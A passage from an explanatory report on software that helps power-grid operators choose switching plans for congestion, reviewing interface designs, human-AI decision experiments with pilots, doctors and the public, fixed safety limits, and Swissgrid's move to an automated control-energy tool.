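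Intraday, the operator has time to build a plan in stages. Suppose plan C consists of plan B's switching action and a second one that can wait until 10:15. The operator can take the first action at 08:30 and the second only if the 10:00 forecast still shows a loading above 100%. Waiting for that forecast keeps the grid simpler if the second action turns out to be unnecessary.

This flexibility is valuable because a few plans fail badly when the forecast is wrong. Fuxjäger and colleagues made switching plans for one forecast and tested them with different wind output. In one test, wind power was 25% higher in the east and 25% lower in the west. More than 75% of the switching actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse. An operator should therefore test each layer under several forecasts before adopting it.

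The day-ahead case starts with four forecasts that all show congestion but disagree on where and how severe it will be. The operator picks two that differ, and the software finds plans for each and tests them under the other. This procedure can miss a good compromise, as in this fictitious example with three plans that need the same switching effort:

| Plan | Loading if the east is sunny | Loading if the west is sunny |
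|---|---|---|
| F | 92% | 110% |
| G | 108% | 93% |
| H | 97% | 98% |

F dominates H under the first forecast, and G dominates H under the second. If each search returns only its Pareto-optimal plans, H never reaches the cross-test, although it is the only plan that stays below 100% under both forecasts. The software should also search for the plan with the lowest worst-case loading across the two forecasts, which is H.

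The design grew out of Koster's thesis at TU Delft, which includes a more detailed mock-up. In one panel, the operator can choose a starting plan, the substations or lines to target, the time frame and a maximum running time. It also shows the expected calculation time. Other screens show how each adopted plan performs as new forecasts arrive, so the operator can see when it starts to fail.

The final evaluation of this design consisted of two 60-minute online sessions, one with a TenneT researcher who knows the control room and one with the lead engineer of the optimisation tool. Control-room operators did not test it. Koster explains that staff shortages made it hard to involve them and that many of the proposed functions did not exist yet. Both participants liked being able to follow a plan over time, and the engineer compared it to watching rain clouds move on a weather radar. The researcher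 found the panel for managing calculations confusing and less relevant to the decision.

The engineer also questioned whether operators need so much control. He thought a good optimiser should ideally do the work on its own once it has the right constraints. This is a reasonable objection to a slider that only makes up for a poor search. It is less convincing when the operator learns something new after the search has started, such as a crew's delay, because somebody still has to add it as a constraint. The 2026 paper reports no test with operators either, so the three ways of working remain proposals.

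### Moving between precomputed trade-offs

Software can also do most of the work in advance. *Geometric Pareto Control* presents a method that first solves many weighted sums, for many grid conditions and many sets of weights. Neural networks then arrange the solutions on a continuous map, where neighbouring points stand for similar actions. During operation, the software moves across this map instead of starting a new optimisation:

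1. It uses the latest measurements to find the grid's position on the map.
2. It calculates a priority for each objective from how close the grid is to its limits.
3. It moves a short distance towards a better trade-off for those priorities.
4. It converts the new position into generator and voltage settings, and cuts off any value outside the equipment's range.

The priorities $\sigma_i$ come from this formula:

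$$\phi_i = e^{k_i \delta_i / \epsilon_i} - 1, \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{\phi_i + \rho}{\sum_j (\phi_j + \rho)}$$

For a safety objective, $\delta_i$ rises from 0 in normal operation to 1 at the limit. For cost, $\delta_i$ is based on the range of costs in the precomputed solutions. $k_i$ and $\epsilon_i$ determine how sharply the priority rises, and $\rho$ gives every objective a basic share. For example, if $k_i/\epsilon_i = 5$, $\rho = 1$, and $\delta$ is 0.2 for line loading, 0.2 for voltage and 0.1 for cost, line loading gets 38% of the priority. If its $\delta$ rises to 0.8, it gets 93%, and cost has little influence until the line loading moves away from its limit.

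The paper tests the method on a 30-bus grid whose line properties differ slightly from the standard model. Over 300 steps, the method broke no limits, and its total was 0.25% worse than that of a full optimisation. Each decision took 12.6 milliseconds. A controller that solves a new optimisation at every step was 0.23% worse than the full optimisation, but it took 1,228.7 milliseconds per decision and broke a limit once. Two reinforcement learning methods broke limits at every step, but they had trained only on the standard model, so the comparison with them is not very informative.

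The results are promising for fast automatic control, but they provide little evidence on whether the method helps an operator choose. A person comparing plans would barely notice the difference between 13 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds. The software also calculates the priorities from the state of the grid, so the operator does not set them. An interface could let the operator move across the map instead, but the paper does not test this.

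The map has other limits for switching. It contains only solutions that some set of weights can find, so it would have missed plan C while plan D was available. The paper suggests adding solutions from the limit method or from a formula that, like a reference point, minimises the worst miss. The method also relies on neighbouring points having similar actions, which suits generator output better than busbar couplers. During maintenance, a map computed with every substation in service would still lead to plan D. Covering more conditions on a larger grid would require many more precomputed fronts.

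### The cost of another round

Each revision takes computing time and the operator's time. If a new search takes three minutes and comparing the results takes five, an hour allows seven rounds. An instant search would allow twelve. If the search takes an hour, as TenneT allows for GridOptions, there is time for one round at most. Once a search takes a minute or two, the time the operator spends comparing results becomes the main limit, and highlighting what has changed since the last round may save more time than a faster computer.

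Some changes take much less computation than others. A new weight, target or forbidden substation does not alter the flows in the remaining topologies, so the software can reuse its load-flow results. Editing a topology requires new calculations for that topology, while a new forecast requires them for every topology. The interface could show an estimated running time before the operator starts a search, as Koster's panel does.

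While the operator revises the options, they can also expire, and during a real-time overload the grid remains at risk. Keeping the best plan so far ready to use would be safer.

On the other hand, an operator can stop too early. Before D became unavailable, someone who added switching actions one at a time might have stopped after seeing the small gain from the second and missed the large gain from the third. Anchoring on the first plan shown could make this more likely.

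Locking can also end the search too early. Suppose the loading starts at 118%. Opening coupler X alone lowers it to 105%, Y alone to 110%, and Z alone to 112%. The operator locks X because it works best and asks for a second action. The best result is now 101%, with X and Y open. Opening Y and Z together would lower the loading to 94%, but the software can't find this plan while X must stay open. The intraday procedure that Koster and colleagues propose has this weakness, because the operator fixes one substation and then searches for the next.

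Locking keeps the new result close to a known one, which Gardner and colleagues see as an advantage. It is an advantage when the operator already has a good plan and wants a small correction. When the remaining plans are all poor, the software should also run a search with the operator's preferences unlocked, while still enforcing safety limits and maintenance restrictions. If it finds a much better plan, the interface can show which lock rules it out.

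Restrictions can also outlast their reason. An operator may rule out a substation until noon because a crew is there, but the crew may leave at ten. Each restriction should therefore show who added it, why, and when it expires.

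## How people choose when a machine supplies the options

An operator who can steer the search still has to choose from its results, and how the software presents them can influence the choice. Researchers have studied this with pilots, doctors and members of the public, but hardly at all with grid operators. Much of the debate is about whether the software should recommend an option or only help people judge the options.

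### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that for many important decisions the software should not recommend anything. In his approach, Evaluative AI, the software may narrow the choices to a few plausible options. The person picks one to examine, and the software lists the evidence for and against it. It can also compare any two options on request.

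He argues that when software recommends an option, people have to judge whether its reasoning is sound as well as judge the situation itself. They also tend to fixate on the recommended option. An explanation often doesn't help, because many people barely read it.

In the running example, the software would not mark any plan as the best. An operator who asked about plan C would learn that it needs only two switching actions and keeps the N-1 loading at 97%, but that the loading exceeds 100% in 29 of 100 versions of the forecast.

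Miller's main example is a skin lesion with several possible diagnoses. Only one is right, and good evidence points towards it. Plans C and D, however, may both be sound, so evidence about their consequences cannot settle which is better. Miller acknowledges that his approach does not help to determine how much people value each outcome. Experiments on tasks with a correct answer therefore show whether people notice a flawed option, but not whether they make good trade-offs.

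He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when an accountable person has time to explore. That includes planning for congestion the evening before, but not handling an overload that needs action within minutes. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence probably takes more mental effort.

### Three experiments with the public

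Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses would have a low, medium or high price. The software calculated how strongly each feature $x$ of a house supported a price range $h$:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

For example, if 60% of high-priced houses are very well built, but only 20% of the others are, good construction adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the score for a high price. A feature that is more common among the other houses lowers that score. When the price ranges are equally common, the software predicts the one with the highest total score. Someone who sees all the evidence could work out the hidden prediction by adding it up, though most people will form only a rough impression.

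One group saw the prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges.

| Result | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (agreed with a wrong prediction) | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance (disagreed with a correct one) | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
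| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person states and the actual outcome, so it penalises confident mistakes most. The group with all the evidence had the best score and took no longer than the others, but it rejected more correct predictions than the group that saw the prediction. This contradicts the claim, made in the GridOptions user evaluation and elsewhere, that Evaluative AI reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

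The software was wrong about six of the 12 houses, and this affects which display looks better. If people behaved the same way with more accurate software, the group shown a plain prediction would be ahead by 6.6 percentage points for each correct prediction, and the group shown all the evidence would be ahead by at most 20.6 points for each wrong one. The two displays would do equally well if the software were right about 76% of the time, and above that a plain prediction would lead to more correct answers. If accepting a wrong prediction did ten times as much damage as rejecting a correct one, the break-even point would rise to about 97%. These figures are only a guide, because people would probably also adjust their behaviour to the software's accuracy.

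In one case the evidence strongly favoured the wrong price range, and all participants followed it. Evidence from a faulty model can mislead people just as a recommendation can.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from the framework. In this preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. The Evaluative AI group had to click buttons to see the evidence for and against.

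| Support | Participants | Brier score | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 s |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 s |
| Evidence | 64 | 0.185 | 56 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 s |
| Evidence on request (Evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 s |

Someone who answered 50% every time would have a Brier score of 0.25. The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, but the Evaluative AI group scored worse than the recommendation group by about three standard errors, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Comparing only the two most extreme groups exaggerates the gap, so this does not prove that Evaluative AI did harm, but it makes a benefit that the study missed unlikely on this task. One reason for the worse score may be that only 63% of the Evaluative AI group opened all the evidence in every round.

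Accuracy alone can also hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. Suppose 50 of 100 plans are safe. One operator approves 35 of the safe plans and 5 of the unsafe ones, while another approves 45 and 15. Both are right 80 times, but the other operator approves three times as many unsafe plans. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell safe from unsafe, $d'$, from the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes, $c$:

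$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of safe plans that a person approves, $F$ is the share of unsafe plans that the person approves, and $Z$ converts a share to a position on the normal curve. Both operators have a $d'$ of 1.81, but $c$ is 0.38 for the cautious one and −0.38 for the other.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures with 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between displays, but people who saw a recommendation had a lower threshold for saying yes ($c$). It was 0.19 lower than without AI when the recommendation came alone, and 0.34 lower when it came with an explanation. People who saw only evidence did not have a significantly lower threshold, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision,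 compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

Whether a lower threshold is a bias depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The threshold without AI was about 1.16, which is very cautious, so moving closer to zero could be an improvement if both mistakes are equally bad. The same shift would be more worrying in a control room, where approving an unsafe plan is usually worse than rejecting a safe one.

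The experiments give some reason to think that withholding a recommendation makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they do not show that it reliably improves decisions. Miller co-wrote both studies that favour his approach, and the study by an independent researcher found no benefit.

### Doctors and pilots

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 medical providers from six US health systems. Each had limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI help in some cases, an AI summary of the patient's information in others, and both a summary and a recommendation from the AI in the rest.

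Participants were more likely to decide correctly with an AI summary and recommendation than without AI, although some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. However, the difference between the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that the recommendation caused the improvement. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed an opinion, and they often used it to check that opinion.

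The study closest to an operator's choice between plans is Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*. They had 32 professional pilots choose diversion airports in a flight simulator, with eight pilots in each of four groups:

- One group had a table and map of nearby airports, without AI.
- One group had up to three recommended airports in an emergency, with yellow and red cells marking possible problems.
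- One group had coloured cells as hints throughout the flight, but never a recommendation.
- One group had hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Every pilot went through three situations in the same order. First an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, then a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and finally Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. In the last case, the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without accounting for the many other Hamburg flights that would also divert there. Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking of the traffic.

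| Result | No AI | Recommendations | Hints | Hints, then recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Time saved after the engine failure, compared with no AI | – | 85 s | 99 s | 119 s |

Only the group given recommendations alone was significantly more over-reliant than the group without AI (p = 0.02). Correcting for the three comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.06. The study also cannot show that hints are safer than recommendations, because if both had the same effect, a gap at least as large as six versus four would appear about 30% of the time.

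The effect on decision speed depended on the situation. After the engine failure, all three kinds of AI support saved time, although the evidence was weaker for recommendations alone (p = 0.066). In the medical emergency, pilots with hints followed by recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference too could be due to chance (p = 0.073). Zhang and colleagues plausibly explain it by noting that many of these pilots had used the hints to prepare a plan before anything went wrong, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm it. In the airport closure, which was not urgent, decision times did not differ significantly.

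The medical emergency also shows why such studies need a group without AI. The software recommended Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it. But seven of the eight pilots without AI chose it too, mainly because it was closest, so the high level of agreement doesn't by itself show heavy reliance on the software.

### The first suggestion

Flight planning provided early evidence that a suggestion can shape a professional's own thinking. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied 30 airline pilots using software for changing a route during a flight. They were concerned with "brittleness", the tendency of software to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, but this works only if that person notices the failure.

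The researchers compared three versions of the software with increasing automation. Pilots sketched routes themselves in the simplest version, while in the most automated one the computer proposed a route without being asked. When the computer's route was poor, pilots who received it automatically were more likely to choose a poor plan than those who had to develop their own.

A companion report with almost the same title, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) draws on this work and concludes that an early suggestion can change how people assess the situation and judge the alternatives. An operator who sees a poor plan first may therefore look at the other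 plans less critically, or not at all.

This pull towards the starting point is called anchoring, and a person's own first idea can have the same effect. Two experiments with non-experts, described by Mastrianni and colleagues, suggest that people under time pressure stay with whatever came first. Rastogi and colleagues showed an AI prediction at the start, and people were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's advice only after people had decided, and people with more time were more willing to accept it.

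Operators asked to choose before they see a recommendation would therefore anchor on their own first choice instead of the recommendation, and choosing first takes time. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure responded faster, and with similar accuracy, when the recommendation came first.

Starting from one option is not always harmful. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it did best. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. If an operator likes plan C at first sight, the most useful next screen may be one that shows the forecasts in which the plan fails.

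Even the order of the rows in a table can determine which options people consider first. After the engine failure, all eight pilots given only recommendations considered the first few airports listed, compared with three of the eight given only hints. In the medical emergency, many pilots considered only the first row. A table that always lists the plan with the lowest weighted sum first in effect recommends that plan, so an operator's table should show how it is sorted and let the operator sort it by another objective.

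### Defaults and red cells

A default is the option that takes effect if nobody does anything. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with about 74,000 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, a considerable effect, but the results varied widely. The studies concern decisions such as consumer purchases and organ donation, so the average can't be used to predict the effect in a control room. Trained operators often have firmer preferences than people filling in a form, but they may have less time.

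A grid always has a default in this sense, because the present topology continues until somebody changes it. If the operator is late or undecided, the result is plan A, with its loading of 118%. A highlighted row, by contrast, takes effect only if the operator selects it. Operators are probably drawn to it because it seems that somebody has judged it to be the best.

Colours can have a similar effect even when the software recommends nothing. In the Hamburg scenario, several airports had slightly wet runways, which the software marked in red. Pilots without AI support mentioned the runways briefly or not at all. Many pilots with AI support found the red cells hard to ignore, although they considered the runways safe enough. One said this made him look more closely at Hanover, the airport to avoid.

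On the grid, showing 103% in red and leaving 97% plain would make plan B look forbidden and plan C look safe, although both exceed the limit in some forecasts. It would be better to reserve red for problems that rule a plan out and to show smaller concerns in words or numbers. Seven of the 32 pilots stressed that highlights have to make sense to be useful.

### How many options are too many?

The two best-known reviews of choice overload seem to conflict. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and found that large sets of options cause problems under conditions such as when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, or people are unsure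 of their own preferences.

The findings are compatible, because an average near zero can include experiments where more options helped and others where they did harm. But most of this research measures whether shoppers buy something or feel satisfied with it, so it doesn't show how many plans an operator can check for flaws.

The conditions are still a useful guide. Few of them apply to an operator comparing four familiar plans on a quiet evening, but nearly all apply to one facing 20 unfamiliar plans during an overload. Good displays may let operators handle more options. Miller cites work by Pfaff and colleagues in which people who could explore their options visually decided faster and more accurately. In the pilot study, six participants found the full table overwhelming, and many wanted AI to hide or play down irrelevant information. A grid tool could show a few plans first and keep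 the rest one click away.

### What the screen leaves out

The pilots' table did not include traffic at Hanover. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table and had encouraged them to think beyond it. Even so, only two of the eight pilots with recommendations alone avoided Hanover because of traffic. Both were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and started with their own ideas.

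The AI does not account for all of this. Three of the eight pilots without AI did not give traffic as a reason either, and some of them chose Berlin simply because it was closer. The gap between five and two could be due to chance. The case does show that a general warning about missing information does not make experienced people remember the missing factor.

For grid operators, the equivalent might be a maintenance crew or a producer that has declared the wrong output. A specific reminder, such as "crew locations not included", might work better than a general warning because it names something the operator can check with a phone call. One pilot proposed an extra column for pilots to fill in themselves, and grid operators could use such a column to record the result of that call for each plan. Neither the reminder nor the column has been tested.

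People can also misunderstand what a displayed figure covers. Seventeen pilots wanted to know what the software took into account, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach. An operator might assume that a plan's start time allows time for staff to reach the substation when it does not.

### Advice in the operator's own style

Air traffic controllers often solve the same conflict in different ways. One may prefer to turn the faster aircraft, while another turns the one that needs the smaller change. *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014) tested whether controllers prefer advice that matches their own style. The researchers recorded how professional controllers solved conflicts in a simulator. Later, they disguised the same conflicts and presented them again with advice that the controllers believed came from software.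 Some of the advice was in fact the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest was a colleague's different solution.

Controllers accepted the advice more often, agreed with it more and responded faster when it was their own solution. This is good evidence that familiarity affects acceptance, because all the advice was workable and came from a professional. But it doesn't show that matching advice to a controller's own solutions leads to better decisions, since controllers may have found those solutions easier to recognise as sound.

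Matching recommendations to an operator's past choices could make a new tool easier to accept, but it could also hide better options. Suppose an operator usually relieves a line by opening coupler X, which lowers the loading to 97% with two switching actions. Opening coupler Y would lower it to 88% with the same number of actions. Software that learns from the operator's past choices would put the plan with X first and might leave Y off the shortlist. The operator would accept the advice, and the software would treat this as further evidence that X is the right choice, even though neither had checked Y.

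Advice in the operator's own style is also much less useful as a second opinion, because it is likely to share the operator's blind spots. A safer system would use style only to choose between plans with nearly equal results, and would always show the best plan that takes a different approach.

### Liking a tool and deciding well with it

People's opinions of a tool are a poor guide to how well they decide with it. Miller asked the audience at a talk to choose between two imaginary friends, one who always gives an answer and defends it, and one who only comments on your ideas. All but three of more than 100 people preferred the one who comments. But in the trauma study, the medical providers liked the version with recommendations best, although some worried that it would bias them.

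People can dislike a design feature because it makes them think harder. Miller describes experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues delayed the AI's advice or made people decide first. This slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked these versions least. A company that chose software by a satisfaction survey might therefore reject the version that helps people catch more mistakes.

Professionals may also like a tool for reasons that have little to do with AI. Of the 32 pilots, 30 said the greatest benefit was having all the information in one place, which the version without AI also provided. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or did not find them helpful.

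Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, provide similar evidence from a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, where 92 people in four groups dealt with three safety-related events. The groups had different alarm displays and used instructions on paper, on a screen or from an AI system. On average, people with paper instructions and prioritised alarms rated the support from their instructions slightly higher than the other groups did. The paper leaves the analysis of performance for later, so, like the ship-routing experiments, it does not show who performed best.

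The results are even harder to apply to operators because operators are trained. The experiments on house prices, incomes and word puzzles involved lay participants, who had little knowledge they could use to correct the software. Professionals know more, but they may also dismiss good advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who made their own judgement first were less likely to use AI advice, even when the AI was more accurate.

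Benk and Miller write that experts are just as susceptible to a lower threshold as novices. But their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the task, and they found that this knowledge did not predict the threshold. That is weak evidence about people with years of training and responsibility for the outcome. For control rooms, the studies of pilots and doctors deserve more weight despite their small samples.

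### A test for control rooms

The test that GridOptions still needs, on past days with known outcomes, could also include time pressure and a highlighted plan. Each operator would plan 24 congested days in a simulator, eight with each of three displays:

- a single recommended plan;
- four plans shown equally, with evidence for and against each;
- the same four plans with one highlighted.

A few extra days with only the operator's usual tools would show which mistakes happen without any of these displays.

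On six of the 24 days, the plan that looks best would have a hidden flaw. On two of those days, the warning would be on the screen, such as an old forecast time. On two others, it would be one click away, such as a note that a switch needs staff on site when nobody is available. On the last two, it would come from outside the software, such as a phone call about a maintenance crew. The Hamburg scenario suggests that operators would miss warnings from outside the software most often.

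A flaw rate of one in four is more than operators would tolerate in a real tool, and it might make them suspicious. The test should therefore begin with several days on which the software works well, as the pilot study did. Operators would have three minutes to plan on half of the days and 20 minutes on the others, for a total of about four and a half hours.

Some flaws should affect all four plans. If a producer has declared the wrong output, every plan may rest on the same wrong forecast. The plans would then look independent despite sharing a mistake, and the right response would be to reject them all and ask for a new search.

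The researchers would record time and satisfaction separately from the two kinds of mistake, accepting a flawed plan and rejecting a sound one. Days with several sound plans have no single correct choice to score, so the researchers could repeat some of them a few weeks later with the rows in a different order. If an operator's choice changed with the row order, it probably depended more on the display than on a stable preference.

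With two flawed days per display, the eight GridOptions users would make only 16 decisions with each display. If operators accepted half of the flawed plans with a single recommendation and a quarter with four equal plans, the difference would be about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. With 24 operators from several grid companies, the same difference would be about 2.6 standard errors. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger if mistakes were much more common among some operators or on some days.

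If four equal plans led operators to accept fewer flawed plans without rejecting more of the sound ones, even when they had only three minutes to decide, grid companies would have a good reason to offer them in real time too. If the benefit appeared only with 20 minutes, it would make more sense to show several plans the evening before and a single tested plan in an emergency.

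## How much of the decision the operator holds

An operator who picks plan C from a list of four makes a decision, but other people have already settled much of it by choosing what the software measures, what it may propose and what counts as unsafe. When the operator has no time to compare the plans, those people may have settled the rest too.

### Choices made before the operator sees a plan

A tool like GridOptions depends on at least five earlier choices. The table shows who typically makes each one and how a company could open it to review.

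| Choice | Who typically makes it | How to open it to review |
|---|---|---|
| Which objectives count | The company, with the developers | Collect operators' reasons for rejecting plans and add any concern that keeps coming up |
| How to measure them | The developers | Rank the plans for past days with a different measure |
| Which actions to allow | The developers, within the company's operating rules | Show how much better the plans would be without each restriction |
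| Which limits are fixed | The engineers who rate the equipment, and the company's security rules | Show the best plan that just misses each limit |
| Which forecast to use | The forecasting staff, and producers who declare their output | Show its source and age, and compare it later with what happened |

The seemingly technical choice of measure can keep a plan off the operator's screen. Suppose plan B and another plan each need one switching action. B has an N-1 loading of 103% for six hours, while the other plan reaches 104% for one hour. If the software compares only the worst hour, B dominates, and the operator never sees the other plan. But B exceeds the limit for six times as long. If the software added up the excess over all the hours, B would score 18 and the other plan only 4.

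Limiting the actions a tool can propose can hide trade-offs from the operator. The first version of GridOptions cannot propose redispatch, so it cannot combine plan B with a small amount of it. If 50 megawatts of redispatch for six hours brought B below 100%, it would cost about €21,600 at the EU's average price of €72 per megawatt-hour. The operator could then weigh that cost against plan C's extra switching action. Because GridOptions cannot show this combined plan, operators can make the comparison only if they think of the plan themselves.

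To find out which settings are worth debating, a company can rerun the search on 100 past days, changing one setting at a time, and count the days on which a better plan appears. If allowing a fourth open coupler produced a plan below 100% on 12 more days, operators and engineers should discuss that restriction. They could keep the restriction without discussing it if the change made no difference on any day.

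Operators should take part in these reviews because they know which plans fail in practice, but so should the other people who bear some of the consequences. For example, an objective that counts switching actions but not redispatch costs favours plans that save the control room work, even if they cost more for the people who pay for redispatch.

### Why a safety limit is usually fixed

Most designers treat safety limits differently from other objectives. They have the software minimise the objectives only among plans that stay within the limit:

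$$\min_x \; (f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(x) \le 100\%$$

Here $L(x)$ is the N-1 loading of plan $x$. In a weighted sum, by contrast, an improvement elsewhere can always offset an overload. If the penalty for a switching action is more than 6 points, plan B scores better than plan C, although B exceeds the limit.

There are good reasons not to let operators accept a higher risk of power cuts to save money. The people who would lose power have no say in the decision, and nobody can reliably price a rare but widespread power cut. A fixed limit on risk also gives every shift the same standard, and an operator under pressure to save money can point to it.

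A 100% limit on loading does not distinguish between 99% and 80%, so software that considers only the limit and the number of switching actions will not favor the wider margin. It is better to keep loading as an objective as well, so that the operator can accept a narrower margin in return for fewer actions, as long as loading stays within the limit.

The limit itself can be disputed, because a line's thermal limit depends on how long the current lasts. Mussi and colleagues distinguish instantaneous from short-duration thresholds. An operator who tolerates 103% for an hour may therefore be relying on a short-term rating that the planning software leaves out. In that case, the company should add the rating to the software instead of leaving each operator to decide when a line may exceed 100%.

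A deeper objection is that an N-1 limit doesn't account for how likely each failure is. Mussi and colleagues describe the trade-off in congestion management as one between an event's impact and its probability. Suppose the failure that would overload a line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any hour, and plan B exceeds the limit for two hours. The chance of an overload is then about 1 in 5,000. If plan C's extra switching action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, C is safer only if an overload would do more than five times as much harm as a switching fault.

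This reasoning is sound if the probabilities are accurate. But failures are rare, and a single storm can make several more likely at once, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. That uncertainty is the best argument for a fixed limit. A company that wants to allow exceptions should define them in advance, for example by duration and weather.

A fixed limit also fails when no plan meets it, because software that strictly enforces a 100% limit would return an empty list just when the operator most needs help. The software should instead return the plans that exceed the limit by the least, clearly mark them as unsafe, and show what redispatch would have to achieve.

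Air traffic supervisors can trade off some safety margins but not others. Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, but the supervisor judges how many aircraft to allow into a sector. Allowing two more breaks no separation rule but leaves the controllers less room for a mistake.

### When there is no time to compare

The last time to decide marks when an action must begin. The time left for choosing is shorter, because the software also has to compute the plans:

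$$\text{time to choose} = \text{deadline} - \text{time to act} - \text{time to compute} - \text{time now}$$

After an overload alarm, the operator may have only until the line heats up and sags so far that it disconnects automatically. If that will happen in 15 minutes, and the search for options takes 3 minutes and switching takes 6, the operator has 6 minutes to choose. If the line can hold for only 5 minutes, even an instant choice would be too late.

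Mussi and colleagues distinguish preventive actions, which operators plan before a foreseeable problem, from remedial actions, which they take in real time. Preventive actions make sense when the lead time is long or the risk is high. Remedial actions must work quickly, and the equipment they need must be available. A switch, for instance, may need a cooling-down period between uses.

When a failure needs a response within seconds, somebody has to choose that response in advance, as a policy or a simple rule. A rule might be to open a certain coupler if a certain line trips and its neighbour exceeds 110%. On a quiet day, operators can compare several such rules on past and simulated failures, just as they compare plans. One rule might trigger often and keep a wide margin, while another triggers rarely and sometimes lets a line run hot.

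Such a rule can also change which plan the operator chooses the evening before. Plan B may be acceptable at 103% if an automatic action would relieve the line immediately after a failure. The grid then stays simpler on days when nothing fails, but its safety depends on the automatic action working.

Operators can keep a good part of a decision made in advance if they help choose the rule, know the conditions it was tested for, and can suspend it when those conditions no longer hold. They lose the decision if an engineering department picks the rule and they learn of it only when it is applied.

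### How Swissgrid automated its support tool

Swissgrid's tool for activating control energy, the reserve power that balances the grid, shows how a company can move from advice to automatic operation. Steiner explains in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that the main difficulty is predicting the imbalance early and activating the energy in the most favourable market. Swissgrid's operators had the necessary data but often lacked the time to analyse it.

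Swissgrid's Optimizer grew out of several master's theses and first served as decision support. Operators were sceptical, since they had been activating control energy for decades. They hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help increase its use, and the teams involved then agreed at a joint meeting to try automation. Between January and May 2025, they turned the tool into an autopilot and put it into operation.

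The Optimizer now predicts the need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval, while operators regularly check and categorise the results. Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, calls the pilot a success but gives no figures for costs, errors or frequency quality.

Automation helps if the tool takes too long to use, but it may not resolve operators' doubts about the tool's advice. Usage can be low because operators have no time for good advice, or because they have seen the advice and think it is poor. Swissgrid could find out which by comparing the Optimizer's past recommendations with what operators did instead, and calculating which would have cost less and kept the grid better balanced. Maximizing the usage rate would not answer this question, because an autopilot reaches 100% whether or not its decisions are good.

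Control energy is nevertheless a better candidate for automation than grid switching. The decision recurs constantly, the result is visible quickly, and once the required amount is known, the remaining task is mainly to minimise cost. Timing probably still involves a trade-off, because activating energy early may give access to cheaper offers, but the energy may turn out to be unnecessary. Somebody at Swissgrid should be able to see how the software makes this trade-off, even though nobody can review each activation.

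### Degrees of automation

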